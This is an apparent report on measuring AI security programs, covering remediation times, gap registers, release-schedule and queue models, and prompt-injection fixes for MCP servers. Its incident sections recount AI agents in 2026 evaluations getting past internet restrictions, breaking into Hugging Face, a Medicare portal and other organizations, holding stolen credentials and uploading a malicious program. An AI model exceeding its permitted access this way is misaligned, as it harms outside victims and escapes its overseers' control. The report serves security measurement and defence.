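| Narrower permissions | The assistant loses access to password-reset messages | The model still obeys the attacker but can reach less |
| Redesign | An employee approves every new outside address | The employee may approve a bad request |
| Accepted risk | A manager decides in writing to leave the weakness | All of it |

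A team can close the ticket after any of these, so a redesigned assistant and a manager's signature count equally in the total of closed tickets.

Changing the code can be a lot of work. For *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 53 flaws in 45 MCP servers. These are programs that offer tools to AI agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Developers had repaired 41 of them, mostly by rewriting insecure code or cleaning the input. The average repair changed 204 lines in three files.

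The researchers propose an easier fix that leaves the server's code unchanged. It adds warnings to the tool descriptions that the model reads and instructs the model to reconsider each tool call. In their test with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 57 percent to 0.04 percent. The flaw is still in the server, though, and the warnings may work less well on a different model. Without the reconsideration step, a warning about the wrong kind of flaw cut the success rate to 10 percent, while a general warning cut it only to 22 percent. The model may have become more cautious without recognizing the specific flaw. A team that relies on such a fix has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

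### Closed tickets and verified fixes

One of the 53 flaws was in a tool that converts web pages to text. An attacker could get an agent to use it to fetch pages from the server's private network. The developer added a check that rejects private addresses, but a user pointed out that the check had the same loopholes as the project it came from. Anyone counting closed tickets would have counted this flaw as successfully fixed.

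Shi and colleagues found that 4 of the 41 repaired flaws, or 9.8 percent, were still exploitable. With so few cases, the 95 percent interval runs from about 4 to 23 percent. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from NIST and two universities, cites a much larger study of general software in which about 7 percent of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the whole vulnerability. At rates of 7 to 10 percent, a program that closes 40 gaps a quarter without testing the fixes should expect three or four of them to fail.

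Testing a fix for an AI weakness takes more runs than teams may expect. If a team requires an attack success rate below 1 percent and accepts a fix after 100 runs without a successful attack, a fix with a true rate of exactly 1 percent will still pass 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). Requiring 300 clean runs reduces that chance to 5 percent. The runs should include variations on the original attack.

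If a fix later fails, time to remediate should still be measured from the original finding. Suppose a team deploys a filter 10 days after a finding, a tester gets past it on day 40, and a better fix passes its test on day 55. The time to remediate is 55 days. If the team opened a new ticket on day 40, it would instead record two fixes, one after 10 days and one after 15, for an average of 12.5 days.

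In *The Metric AI Security is Missing*, Moore (2026) proposes a stricter measure, "mean time to durable improvement." The clock starts when someone detects unsafe behavior by an AI system. It stops only after the team has contained the problem, traced its causes, strengthened the guardrails, removed excess permissions, retrained or revalidated the AI, updated its governance and checked that nobody can easily repeat the behavior. Moore would measure containment time separately.

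The final check is the most valuable part of the proposal, and time to remediate already includes it if it is measured to a verified fix. The governance step makes it harder to say when remediation ends, because people can disagree about when a policy is good enough. Moore offers no data, and he recommends triggering the whole process by monitoring agents' behavior, which is what software sold by his employer, Exabeam, does. He also predicts that response times will get worse at first because companies will see problems they used to miss. That may be true, but the figures would look the same if a team were getting slower.

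### The share fixed and the half-life

A mean time to remediate covers only the weaknesses that someone fixed. In a hypothetical example, two teams each start with 100 findings.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Findings fixed | 40, each after 10 days | 90, each after 30 days |
| Mean time to remediate | 10 days | 30 days |
| Half-life | Not reached | 30 days |
| Open after 90 days | 60 | 10 |

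Team A looks three times as fast, but it has left six times as many weaknesses open. Reporting the share of weaknesses fixed alongside the mean time to remediate would correct that impression.

The half-life, the time until half of all findings have a fix, combines the two. It includes findings that are still open, just as a survival curve includes exercises that end before anyone recognizes the attack. Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) calls it the best single measure of remediation for this reason. Among Cobalt's customers, the half-life of high-risk findings was 10 days at the top-performing organizations and 249 days in the bottom tenth. The half-life does not measure what happens to the slower half of findings, so a team could leave 45 percent of its findings open forever without changing it.

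### Cobalt's data on AI weaknesses

Cobalt sells penetration tests, in which hired testers attack a customer's systems and report what they find. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyzes more than 16,500 of these tests at nearly 3,000 organizations over five years. Cobalt gives further figures in *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) and *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026), and figures for the previous year in *The LLM Security Blind Spot*.

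| | AI and language-model applications | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk share of findings | 32% | 12% across all tests |
| High-risk findings fixed, 2026 | 38% | 77% for APIs |
| High-risk findings fixed, 2025 | 21% | 69% across all tests |
| Median time to fix, 2026 | 36 days | 39 days at the median organization |
| Median time to fix, 2025 | 19 days | Not given |

Companies have left 62 percent of serious AI weaknesses open, compared with 23 percent of those in APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The AI weaknesses they did fix took about as long to fix as other serious weaknesses. Unless many of the open AI findings are very recent, the half-life of AI findings (the time it takes to fix half of them) is far longer than 36 days, and the companies may never fix half.

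The median time to fix AI weaknesses rose from 19 days in 2025 to 36 days in 2026, while the share of findings fixed rose from 21% to 38%. Cobalt calls this a paradox and attributes it to teams fixing only the easy findings in 2025 and taking on harder ones in 2026. That is plausible, but teams may also have become slower at the start. Of every 100 findings, they fixed about 11 within 19 days in 2025 and 19 within 36 days in 2026. If at least 11 of those 19 were fixed within 19 days, teams were as quick as before and also fixed harder problems, but if only 5 were, teams were slower at first and made up for it later. The share of all findings fixed within 19 days in each year would show which explanation is right.

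The gap between AI and other software may also be partly due to the age of the findings. Customers began testing AI applications later than websites and APIs, so their AI findings may be newer and have had less time to be fixed. Comparing the share of findings fixed within 90 days of being reported would remove this difference.

In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, chief technology officer Gunter Ollmann gives another explanation, attributing the low rate largely to problems inside the models, which a customer often can't fix directly. Prompt injection, the most frequent AI finding in Cobalt's tests, fits that description. Ollmann recommends continuous penetration testing, which Cobalt sells, and blocking the models' access to data. Only blocking access would fix anything, and a customer can do it without waiting for the model's vendor.

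Cyentia did the analysis independently, but the data cover only organizations that hired Cobalt, and the two published the report together. The accompanying survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners is less directly tied to Cobalt's business. In it, 57 percent of executives said that their organization consistently meets its deadlines for fixes, but only 15 percent of practitioners agreed. The test data support the practitioners, since Cobalt reports that companies often set a 7-day deadline for high-risk findings and the median organization took 39 days.

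### How long vendors take

Customers who depend on a vendor for a fix need to know how long vendors take. The few independent studies show wide variation. In the MCP study, developers took an average of 37.3 days to fix the flaws they fixed. The 12 unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the researchers stopped collecting data. Including them at that age raises the average to about 50 days, which is a minimum because they were still unfixed. Only 37 of the 53 flaws, or 70 percent, had a fix that worked.

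*Whisper Leak* (2025) allows an unusually clean comparison of remediation times because its researchers reported the same flaw to 28 language model providers, starting in June 2025. The flaw lets an eavesdropper infer the topic of an encrypted conversation from the size and timing of its packets. OpenAI and xAI mitigated the flaw in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act, and several had not responded by November despite repeated attempts to reach them.

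The average for the four named fixes would be a little under three months, but it would leave out most of the 28 providers, including those that decided against a fix. The study's results also predate the vendors' fixes, so they can't show how well those fixes work.

Flaws in the ordinary software around AI models are much more likely to get a fix. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examined the packages that language-model projects depend on. Maintainers fixed 68.9 percent of the flaws before public disclosure and 28 percent afterwards, and left 3.1 percent unfixed. The fixes made after disclosure took a median of 25 days, or 15 for critical flaws. The contrast with Cobalt's 38 percent gives some support to Ollmann's explanation, since maintainers can fix a package with a conventional patch. But the study's times end when the maintainer releases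 a patch, and a project is protected only once it installs it.

Some reports never enter a vendor's records because the vendor considers the problem out of scope. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), Google and Microsoft were the first vendors to state clearly that AI vulnerabilities were in scope, and did so only in 2023. A vendor can therefore show short fix times while rejecting the most difficult reports. The customer's own register should still list a weakness as open if the vendor rejected the report of it.

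### Omelchenko's model of release schedules

A fix doesn't protect a system until it is installed. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that software patches can take more than six months to reach 90 percent of a company's computers. Omelchenko (2026), in *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model*, argues that even an accurate average of this delay hides the schedule on which fixes go live.

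Suppose fixes become ready at random times, releases come every T days, and each release installs a share α of the fixes that are waiting. The mean wait is

T/2 + T × (1 − α)/α.

The first term is the average wait for the next release, and the rest is the extra wait for fixes that a release leaves out. The mean wait is 30 days if a release every two months installs all waiting fixes, a monthly release installs two-thirds of them, or a release every two weeks installs 40 percent.

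Omelchenko compares these schedules in a model where attackers move toward the methods that work best and defenders respond after a delay. A small disturbance, such as a sudden rise in one kind of attack, can die down as defenses catch up, or it can grow from release to release because attackers adjust faster than fixes go live. Capacity is the highest attacker pressure at which disturbances still die down.

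Pressure measures how much attackers gain by switching methods. To calculate it, a team rates how well two methods of attack still work against two defensive approaches, from 0 (reliably blocked) to 2 (repeatable). In Omelchenko's example, exploiting software flaws scores 0.20 against a defense that focuses on patching and 1.85 against one that focuses on accounts. Abusing valid accounts scores 1.84 against the first defense and 0.20 against the second. The pressure is ((0.20 − 1.84 − 1.85 + 0.20) ÷ 2)², or about 2.71, which is high because each defense stops one method but barely hinders the other.

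All four schedules in the table have a mean wait of 30 days, and the model adds a fixed 15 days for work such as testing and approval. The last two columns are calculated from the formula's assumptions, with fixes chosen at random for each release.

| Release schedule | Capacity | Capacity lost | Fixes live within a week | Fixes that wait over 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 2.77 | None | 21% | 14% |
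| Every 15 days | 2.73 | 1.3% | 19% | 13% |
| Every 30 days | 2.62 | 5.2% | 16% | 11% |
| Every 60 days | 2.29 | 17.4% | 12% | 0% |

Someone who knew only the 30-day mean would assume the continuous case and a capacity of 2.77. With releases every two months, the capacity in the model is 17.4 percent lower. A pressure of 2.71 would then exceed what the defenses can handle, even though it is below 2.77.

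The every-two-months schedule does worst even though no fix waits more than 60 days. Few of its fixes go live early, so the defenses respond late and all at once. A company that cared only about its longest waits would prefer this schedule. The model's ranking therefore matters most when attackers keep changing their methods, and less for a single flaw that must not stay open.

All these cases are hypothetical, and Omelchenko chose the scores to produce a clear example. The example assumes that a team can score attacks to within about a hundredth of a point on a two-point scale. If the two high scores were each off by up to 0.05, the pressure could be anywhere from 2.54 to 2.87, and a team could no longer tell from the model whether the defenses are within capacity even with continuous releases.

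The percentages lost are more robust. When Omelchenko varied the attackers' speed of adjustment 16-fold, the loss stayed between 12 and 17 percent for releases every two months, between 3 and 8 percent for monthly releases and below 2 percent for releases every two weeks. Installing fixes on different groups of machines on different dates reduced the loss for monthly releases only from 5.2 to 5.0 percent. These percentages are not probabilities of a breach.

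Without running the model, a program can apply its main point by reporting its release schedule next to the mean remediation time and keeping emergency fixes separate. If a team makes 10 emergency fixes in 3 days each and 30 routine ones in 39 days each, the mean is 30 days, which describes neither group. For the email assistant, the operator might update the filter every day but receive a new model from the vendor only every few months, so it needs to report separate times for filter fixes and model fixes.

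### Faghani's queue model

The delay also depends on how much work is waiting. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, treats remediation as a queue and asks what happens if AI tools speed up the discovery of weaknesses. In each period,

change in backlog = valid findings that arrive − findings the team fixes.

If 30 valid findings arrive each week and the team can fix 25, the backlog grows by 5 a week, or 65 in a 13-week quarter. A team that fixes findings in order of arrival would then take 65 ÷ 25 = 2.6 weeks to reach a new one. After a year the backlog would be 260 and the wait more than ten weeks, although the team still fixes 25 findings a week. If the team fixes the newest or easiest findings first, its mean time to remediate may not rise, because the average excludes findings that remain unfixed.

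In the model, the number of arrivals depends on how fast the tools search, how many hidden weaknesses are left and what share of the findings is valid. A tool that triples the speed of discovery triples arrivals at first, but arrivals decline as the hidden weaknesses run out. In the long run, arrivals can't exceed the rate at which the company introduces new weaknesses. If that rate is 20 a week, the team in the example will eventually have 5 fixes a week to spare and can clear the 65 extra findings in another quarter. If the rate is 30 a week, the backlog will keep growing until the team fixes more weaknesses or the company introduces fewer.

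Faghani also assumes that an overloaded team gets worse at choosing what to fix first. The quality of its choices is

1 ÷ (1 + γ × overload),

where overload is the share by which arrivals exceed the number of findings the team can assess. If it can assess 25 of the 30 weekly arrivals, the overload is 20 percent. With γ set to 1, quality falls to 83 percent, and dividing by it makes the company's exposure 20 percent higher than the backlog alone would. The direction of the effect is believable, but γ is an assumption that each team would have to estimate from its own records.

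Faghani's simulation of 260 connected systems uses invented data too, and one of its conclusions doesn't match its results. The abstract says that in networks with a few highly connected hubs, segmentation, which limits how far an intruder can move between systems, can reduce the spread of an attack more than faster remediation can. In the results for such a network, doubling the remediation capacity gave a risk score of 0.66, while cutting the strength of the connections by 60 percent gave 0.83. Doing both gave 0.62. The simulation therefore supports doing both, but not choosing segmentation over faster remediation.

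Public records from general software show signs of the overload that Faghani describes. Lbath and colleagues report that the number of published vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. They also compare programs that send maintainers a few carefully selected reports with programs that send many. Maintainers fixed 94 percent of the 87 reports from Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for flaws. They fixed 25 percent of the 1,871 reports from Anthropic that an outside firm had reviewed first, and 5 percent of the 3,216 that Anthropic sent directly.

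The researchers caution that the programs also differ in the validity, severity and age of their reports. Bulk reports also had low fix rates before AI tools. In an earlier automated program, 26 percent of reports were fixed within 90 days.

The median time from report to fix, the usual measure of speed, changed little despite the large influx of reports. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that gives vendors 120 days to fix each flaw. The median was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Vendors may have kept up with these selected reports, perhaps because of the deadline. But the median covers only fixed cases, so it would also have stayed flat if vendors had left more reports unfixed.

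### What the size of the gap register shows

An AI security program's gap register is itself a backlog, so the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a register starts the quarter with 100 entries, and the team finds 60 gaps and closes 40. The register grows to 120, which makes the program look worse. Another team also starts with 100 entries but has nearly stopped looking for gaps. It finds 5, closes 15 and reports a drop to 90. The next table assumes that each program actually had 200 weaknesses at the start, no new ones appeared and every fix works.

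| | Kept looking | Nearly stopped looking |
|---|---|---|
| In the register at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Found | 60 | 5 |
| Closed | 40 | 15 |
| In the register at the end | 120 | 90 |
| Weaknesses nobody has found | 40 | 95 |
| All remaining weaknesses | 160 | 185 |

The program with the longer register has fewer weaknesses left and has recorded three-quarters of them, while the other program has recorded fewer than half of its own.

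In practice nobody knows the total, and a growing register can also be a bad sign. If the 60 gaps came from new agents that the company connected during the quarter, the first program has 220 weaknesses left instead of 160. To tell the two cases apart, the register should record roughly when each gap began, as well as when someone found it. The date the affected agent or tool went live is often close enough.

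A useful quarterly report shows how the register changed and what is in it. The report below describes the register that grew from 100 gaps to 120. Of the 60 gaps found that quarter, 3 were old ones that had come back.

| | All gaps | High severity |
|---|---|---|
| Open at the start | 100 | 20 |
| Newly found | 57 | 12 |
| Reopened | 3 | 2 |
| Closed after a verified fix | 40 | 15 |
| Open at the end | 120 | 19 |
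| Of these, fix deployed but not yet verified | 9 | 3 |
| Of these, risk accepted | 6 | 1 |
| Of these, open for more than 90 days | 45 | 4 |

The register grew by 20 percent, but the number of serious gaps fell by one even though the team found or reopened 14. The report also shows that the team could have reported a lower total without doing any more work. Closing gaps at deployment would have cut the total from 120 to 111, and removing the accepted risks would have cut it to 105.

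Accepting a risk is legitimate, especially if only the vendor can fix the model. The risk should stay in the register, with the name of the person who accepted it, the reason and a review date, because attackers can still use the weakness. If accepted risks are removed, a team under pressure to shorten its register will find that accepting them is the easiest way. If the number of accepted high-severity gaps rises from quarter to quarter, the program is postponing its hardest problems.

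The average age of open gaps falls whenever the team finds many new ones, so the number open for more than 90 days is easier to interpret. The team can also report what share of the gaps it found in a quarter had a verified fix within 90 days. That share accounts for gaps nobody fixed and doesn't change when the team finds more gaps the next quarter, but it isn't available until 90 days after the quarter ends.

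A verified fix can stop working when the vendor updates the model or someone gives the assistant a new tool. The team should retest a sample of its closed gaps each quarter, and all the serious ones after a major change. The report should give reopened gaps as a percentage of those retested, because running more retests will find more failures even if the fixes are no less reliable.

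## Incident case reports and studies of losses

Companies seldom publish their gap registers or incident logs, so outsiders can rarely check how long a real attack went unnoticed. In 2026, however, several AI developers disclosed that their own agents had entered other organizations' computers without permission, mostly during tests or training. Some developers gave dates for each step. These intrusions are unusual because no criminal carried them out, but they show how time to detect and time to remediate work as measures on real cases.

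### Five timelines

In the largest case, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The dates for this case come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and a technical report that OpenAI released in August. Another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs that case from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November.

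Anthropic reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a fourth in a later assessment, which Infosecurity Magazine dates to September 9. Google has said less about its three incidents. The Google row relies on ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

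| Incident | Start | First recognized | Containment | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face, in the week of July 13; OpenAI, July 19–20 | Hugging Face, by July 16; OpenAI, from July 19 | July 20 | Hugging Face, July 16; OpenAI, July 21 |
| OpenAI agent at the Medicare portal | June 19 (June 18 in the US) | OpenAI, by August 12 | September 15 | September 10 | September 24 |
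| Three Anthropic incidents | Earliest in April | Anthropic, July 24 | All cyber evaluations stopped July 23 | July 27, with one organization still not reached on July 30 | July 30 |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January | Anthropic, August | No date given | By September 9 | September 9 |
| Three Google incidents | May | No date given | Gemini stopped by itself | No date given | September 18 |

The next table converts these dates into days since the start. Where a company gives only the month, the table shows the shortest and longest possible intervals. Attribution means working out whose agent was responsible.

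| Incident | Detection | Attribution | Notice | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2–5 (Hugging Face), 8 (OpenAI) | 9 | 9 | 5 (Hugging Face), 10 (OpenAI) |
| Medicare portal | 54 or fewer | 54 or fewer | 83 | 97 |
| Anthropic, earliest of the three | 85–114 | 85–114 | 88–117 | 91–120 |
| Anthropic, fourth | 182–242 | 182–242 | 251 or fewer | 221–251 |
| Google | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 110–140 |

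The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the Medicare access to June 18, in US time, and the notice to September 10, in Australian time. The dates are 84 days apart, but the delay was 83 days when both are put in the same time zone. One day hardly matters over 12 weeks, but mixing San Francisco and Sydney times, which are 17 hours apart at that time of year, would badly distort a detection time of four hours. An incident log should therefore use one time zone throughout.

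### When OpenAI detected the problem

On July 19, eight days after the intrusion at Hugging Face began, an alert from OpenAI's monitoring led to its discovery. The monitoring had already raised alerts about the agents' activity on June 27 and July 5. On June 27, responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, they found that agents had taken over an internal service, and the responders took the service offline and rebuilt it. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again on July 8.

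Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI writes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The company's time to detect depends heavily on which events mark the start and the end.

| Start of the clock | End of the clock | Time to detect |
|---|---|---|
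| May 26, agents get past their internet restrictions | July 19, alert | 54 days |
| July 8, agents reach the internet again | July 19, alert | 11 days |
| July 11, intrusion at Hugging Face begins | July 20, OpenAI makes the connection | 9 days |
| July 11, intrusion at Hugging Face begins | June 27, alert about the agents' earlier activity | −14 days |

The result is negative because OpenAI's staff noticed the behavior before it did any harm outside the company, but they did not understand how serious it was. An internal team had seen agents on the internet without permission around May 26. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand in early July what the agents' messages to one another meant.

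This incident is hard to fit to the rule that time to detect ends when a person recognizes the attack. On June 27, people opened the alert, identified the source and made the wrong decision. The detection would have appeared as working on a coverage map, and the alert would have counted as usable in a replay test. A program could capture this kind of failure by recording both when someone first looked at the activity and when someone first rated its severity correctly. Here those dates would be June 27 and July 19 or 20, and most of the delay falls between them.

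Hugging Face was faster, but it still changed its alerting afterwards so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents had moved through its internal systems over a weekend, and the change suggests that this slowed the company's response. A program that runs its timed exercises only in office hours would not discover such a delay.

### Attribution, notice and publication

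Hugging Face recognized the intrusion within days but did not know who was behind it. When it published its disclosure on July 16, it had reported the attack to law enforcement but still couldn't name the model the agents used. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's own agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion.

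Hugging Face could detect the attack from its own records, but attributing it took records from both companies. In the Medicare and Anthropic cases, attribution came with detection because each developer was searching its own agents' records. A victim that finds an intruder in its logs lacks this advantage, so a long time to attribution doesn't mean its detection is poor.

The time taken to notify an affected organization depends more on decisions than on technology. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. In the Medicare case, it had logged the incident by August 12 but waited another 29 days to write to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents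 by Australian inquiry*. He added that it was better to inform people even with partial information.

OpenAI sent the email to an address for tips from the public at 2:42 in the morning, and the agency's security team found it 35 and a half hours later. The team confirmed the weakness on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening, five and a half days after the email and 88 days after the agent got in. The prime minister's office heard about it on September 19. "Notice" could end at any of these points, but a report that stops at the sent email leaves out delays that the recipient could fix.

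KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon also told the inquiry OpenAI had alerted the New South Wales government to a more recent hack within 48 hours, because it now monitors models in real time during training. KBC doesn't make clear whether the 48 hours ran from the hack or from its discovery. If they ran from the hack, the drop from 83 days to 2 is a large improvement. If they ran from the discovery, the comparable Medicare figure is at least 29 days, because OpenAI had logged that incident by August 12.

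The companies also went public at very different times. Anthropic published six days after it found its first three incidents. Google said it saw no need for an announcement because its safeguards had worked as intended, and it confirmed the events only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, citing Reuters, quotes Google as saying it had ensured that the three companies "were made aware," but gives no date for that. A company can notify those affected promptly and still publish late, so an outsider can't calculate the notification date from the publication date.

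Victims can slow publication too. An official at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the Medicare breach without mutual agreement. The Australian public learned of the breach on September 24, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it at a press conference, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He complained that OpenAI had taken far too long to tell the government, which had by then known for two weeks.

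### Several dates for containment

OpenAI took ten days to complete containment, which most incident logs show as a single event. Responders began to stop the evaluation less than six hours after the alert on July 19, and they blocked it completely on July 20. By July 23 OpenAI had shut down the research models it knew to be involved, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main one. It found and shut down another version on July 29. A report could therefore give the containment time as under six hours, measured to the first action, or ten days, measured to the last.

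In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious program to a public software library. The library's automatic security removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 computers had run it. Anthropic found the incident much later, when it reviewed its records. A security team that recorded only its own time to detect would miss that an outside defense had limited the damage within about an hour.

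### Who found the incidents first

Hugging Face found the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so for OpenAI's security program this was a case discovered by an outsider. In the Anthropic and Medicare cases, the developers found incidents that the victims had not noticed. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected anything, and Kwon agreed that Services Australia's breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

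Most of the discoveries in the table's five rows go back to the first one, and perhaps only one detection was not prompted by someone else's disclosure. OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 followed Hugging Face's detection, and Anthropic began its own review two days later in response to that disclosure. OpenAI found the Medicare access in a review it started after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic told its testing partner, Irregular, about the incidents on July 27, and Irregular informed all the affected AI developers in late July, including Google, whose incidents had occurred in Irregular's tests.

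The long detection times in the table therefore mostly reflect when someone decided to look. Little can be learned from them about the developers' normal monitoring, except that it had failed to find these cases. A search on July 24 finds an April incident after about three months and a July 3 incident after three weeks, even though the monitoring was the same for both. The program needs to label cases found by such a search so that it can report them separately from those found by its regular monitoring.

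A search for past incidents can also miss some of them. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic explains in a later assessment that this search missed some runs with internet access, including the one from January. It then searched about 481 million records, using an automatic filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

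Finding all the known cases is a sensible check on a search, but with only four cases, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the search's detection rate runs from 51 to 100 percent. The true rate could be even lower for unfamiliar incidents, because Anthropic designed the wider search after it had seen these four. A team can run a harder check by having someone else plant a few dozen artificial cases in the records without saying where.

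### Why these cases give no industry average

Companies chose which cases to describe, or newspapers and governments forced them to, so the average detection time across these cases is not a reliable estimate of how long AI developers take to notice an escaped agent. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified over 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity" by September 26. Only a handful of those cases have a public timeline with dates for each step.

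The missing cases could raise or lower an average. Many of the 100 notices may concern trivial events that OpenAI noticed quickly, but others may concern events that lasted longer than any in the table. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two further incidents as critical and did not discover or disclose them until months later. OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025, so it could still find incidents that are almost a year old.

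The cases also differ in whether the agent was meant to have internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4, in which the testers had deliberately given the model access. In Anthropic's own incidents, the access was a mistake. The agent went further than it should have in both cases, but a monitor that looks for unexpected internet connections could detect only Anthropic's incidents.

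For an ordinary company, the published cases are more useful as exercises than as benchmarks. Its security team could use the Medicare timeline to ask how long an email to the company's public security address would wait, and who could take the affected system offline. The team could then send such an email at 2:42 on a Thursday morning and measure the wait.

### Costs in the incident reports

The timelines contain little about money, except for the cost of searching. According to Information Age, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. At that rate, a 60-day review would cost at least $30 million. That sum is partly a loss from the incidents and partly an investment in detection. A company could record it as either, so a program that reports losses has to decide in advance how to classify such spending.

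Case reports can't show whether better security measures lead to smaller losses, because they cover only organizations that had an incident and offer no comparison with similar organizations that didn't. Answering that question requires data on many companies, with and without incidents.

### Why more security can go with more incidents

Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme reviewed such studies for general computer security in *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021). They found that simple comparisons can produce the absurd result that companies that spend more on security or install more updates suffer more break-ins. They explain that threat (how much attackers want to get in) and exposure (how much there is to attack) influence both security and incidents. A bank attracts more attackers than a bakery and has more systems they can reach, so it buys more security and still has more incidents.

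The effect can be large, for example, if strong security halves every company's chance of an incident but most of the companies that buy it are heavily exposed.

| | Strong security | Weak security |
|---|---|---|
| Highly exposed companies | 160 incidents at 800 companies (20%) | 80 incidents at 200 companies (40%) |
| Less exposed companies | 4 incidents at 200 companies (2%) | 32 incidents at 800 companies (4%) |
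| All companies | 164 incidents at 1,000 companies (16.4%) | 112 incidents at 1,000 companies (11.2%) |

Strong security halves the incident rate within each row of similar companies. But in the last row, which covers all companies, those with strong security have incidents almost one and a half times as often as the rest. Someone who saw only that row might wrongly conclude that strong security makes incidents more likely.

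Companies tend to buy security after an incident, and those with better monitoring recognize attacks that others miss. Both make security look less effective than it is when companies' recorded incidents are compared.

Woods and Böhme found that when studies took threat and exposure into account, indicators of security helped explain which organizations had break-ins, especially in studies that combined several indicators. A single number, such as the budget or the speed of updates, is a weak sign of how secure an organization is, and the measurement error hides part of security's effect on break-ins.

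For an AI security program, this means recording exposure next to each posture measure. Useful figures include the number of agents, the number that read text from outsiders, and the number that can send data or money out of the company. If incidents double while the number of such agents triples, the rate per agent has fallen by a third. Threat is harder to measure, but counting attempted attacks on an unchanged decoy each quarter would give a rough indication.

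### What insurers can see

Cyber insurers have a rare combination of data on security and losses. They collect information about a customer's security before any attack, through questionnaires and scans of its internet-facing systems, and later see which customers file claims and for how much. This removes one of the problems above, because a security measure recorded before an incident can't be a reaction to it.

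Coalition and At-Bay, two American companies that sell cyber insurance and security services, have both reported more claims among customers that used certain remote-access devices, which let employees reach the company's network from outside. The result is plausible, since attackers often exploit such devices, but these comparisons don't isolate the devices' effect, because companies that still run them may also have older systems and smaller security teams.

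Claims data have other gaps. Insurers turn away some of the weakest applicants, so their customers are more alike than companies in general, which can make a security measure look less important than it is. Companies may not file claims for losses below the deductible. Insurers also benefit from results that favor the security products they sell or require. Unless the claims form includes a question about AI, a loss caused by a hijacked AI assistant may be recorded only as fraud or data theft.

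No published study seems to have shown that companies with higher coverage of ATLAS techniques, lower attack success rates or shorter remediation times for AI weaknesses lose less money. Evidence from general computer security makes it likely that they do, but it doesn't support a claim that ten more points of coverage will save a particular sum.

A study of whether stronger defenses reduce losses would need many companies. Suppose 2 percent of companies with weak AI defenses suffer a serious loss from an attack on an AI system each year, and strong defenses cut that to 1 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need to follow about 2,300 companies of each kind for a year. They would need more companies to adjust for differences in threat and exposure, and still more to compare the size of losses, because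 a few very large losses dominate the total. A large insurer could run a study of this size. A single program can't use its own losses to tell whether it is improving, because it has perhaps one serious loss in a decade.

### Herley's asymmetry

Even a long period without losses would not show which defenses a program needs. In *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research points out that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure.

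Nobody can demonstrate that a system is secure, so nobody can refute advice that says a security measure is necessary. Suppose someone claims that the email assistant can't be secure without an approval step. To refute this, a critic would have to produce a secure assistant that has no approval step. Even if the company has run such an assistant for five years without an incident, the person who made the claim can answer that the attack is still to come. The claim that an approval step is sufficient is easier to test, because a single attack that gets past the step refutes it.

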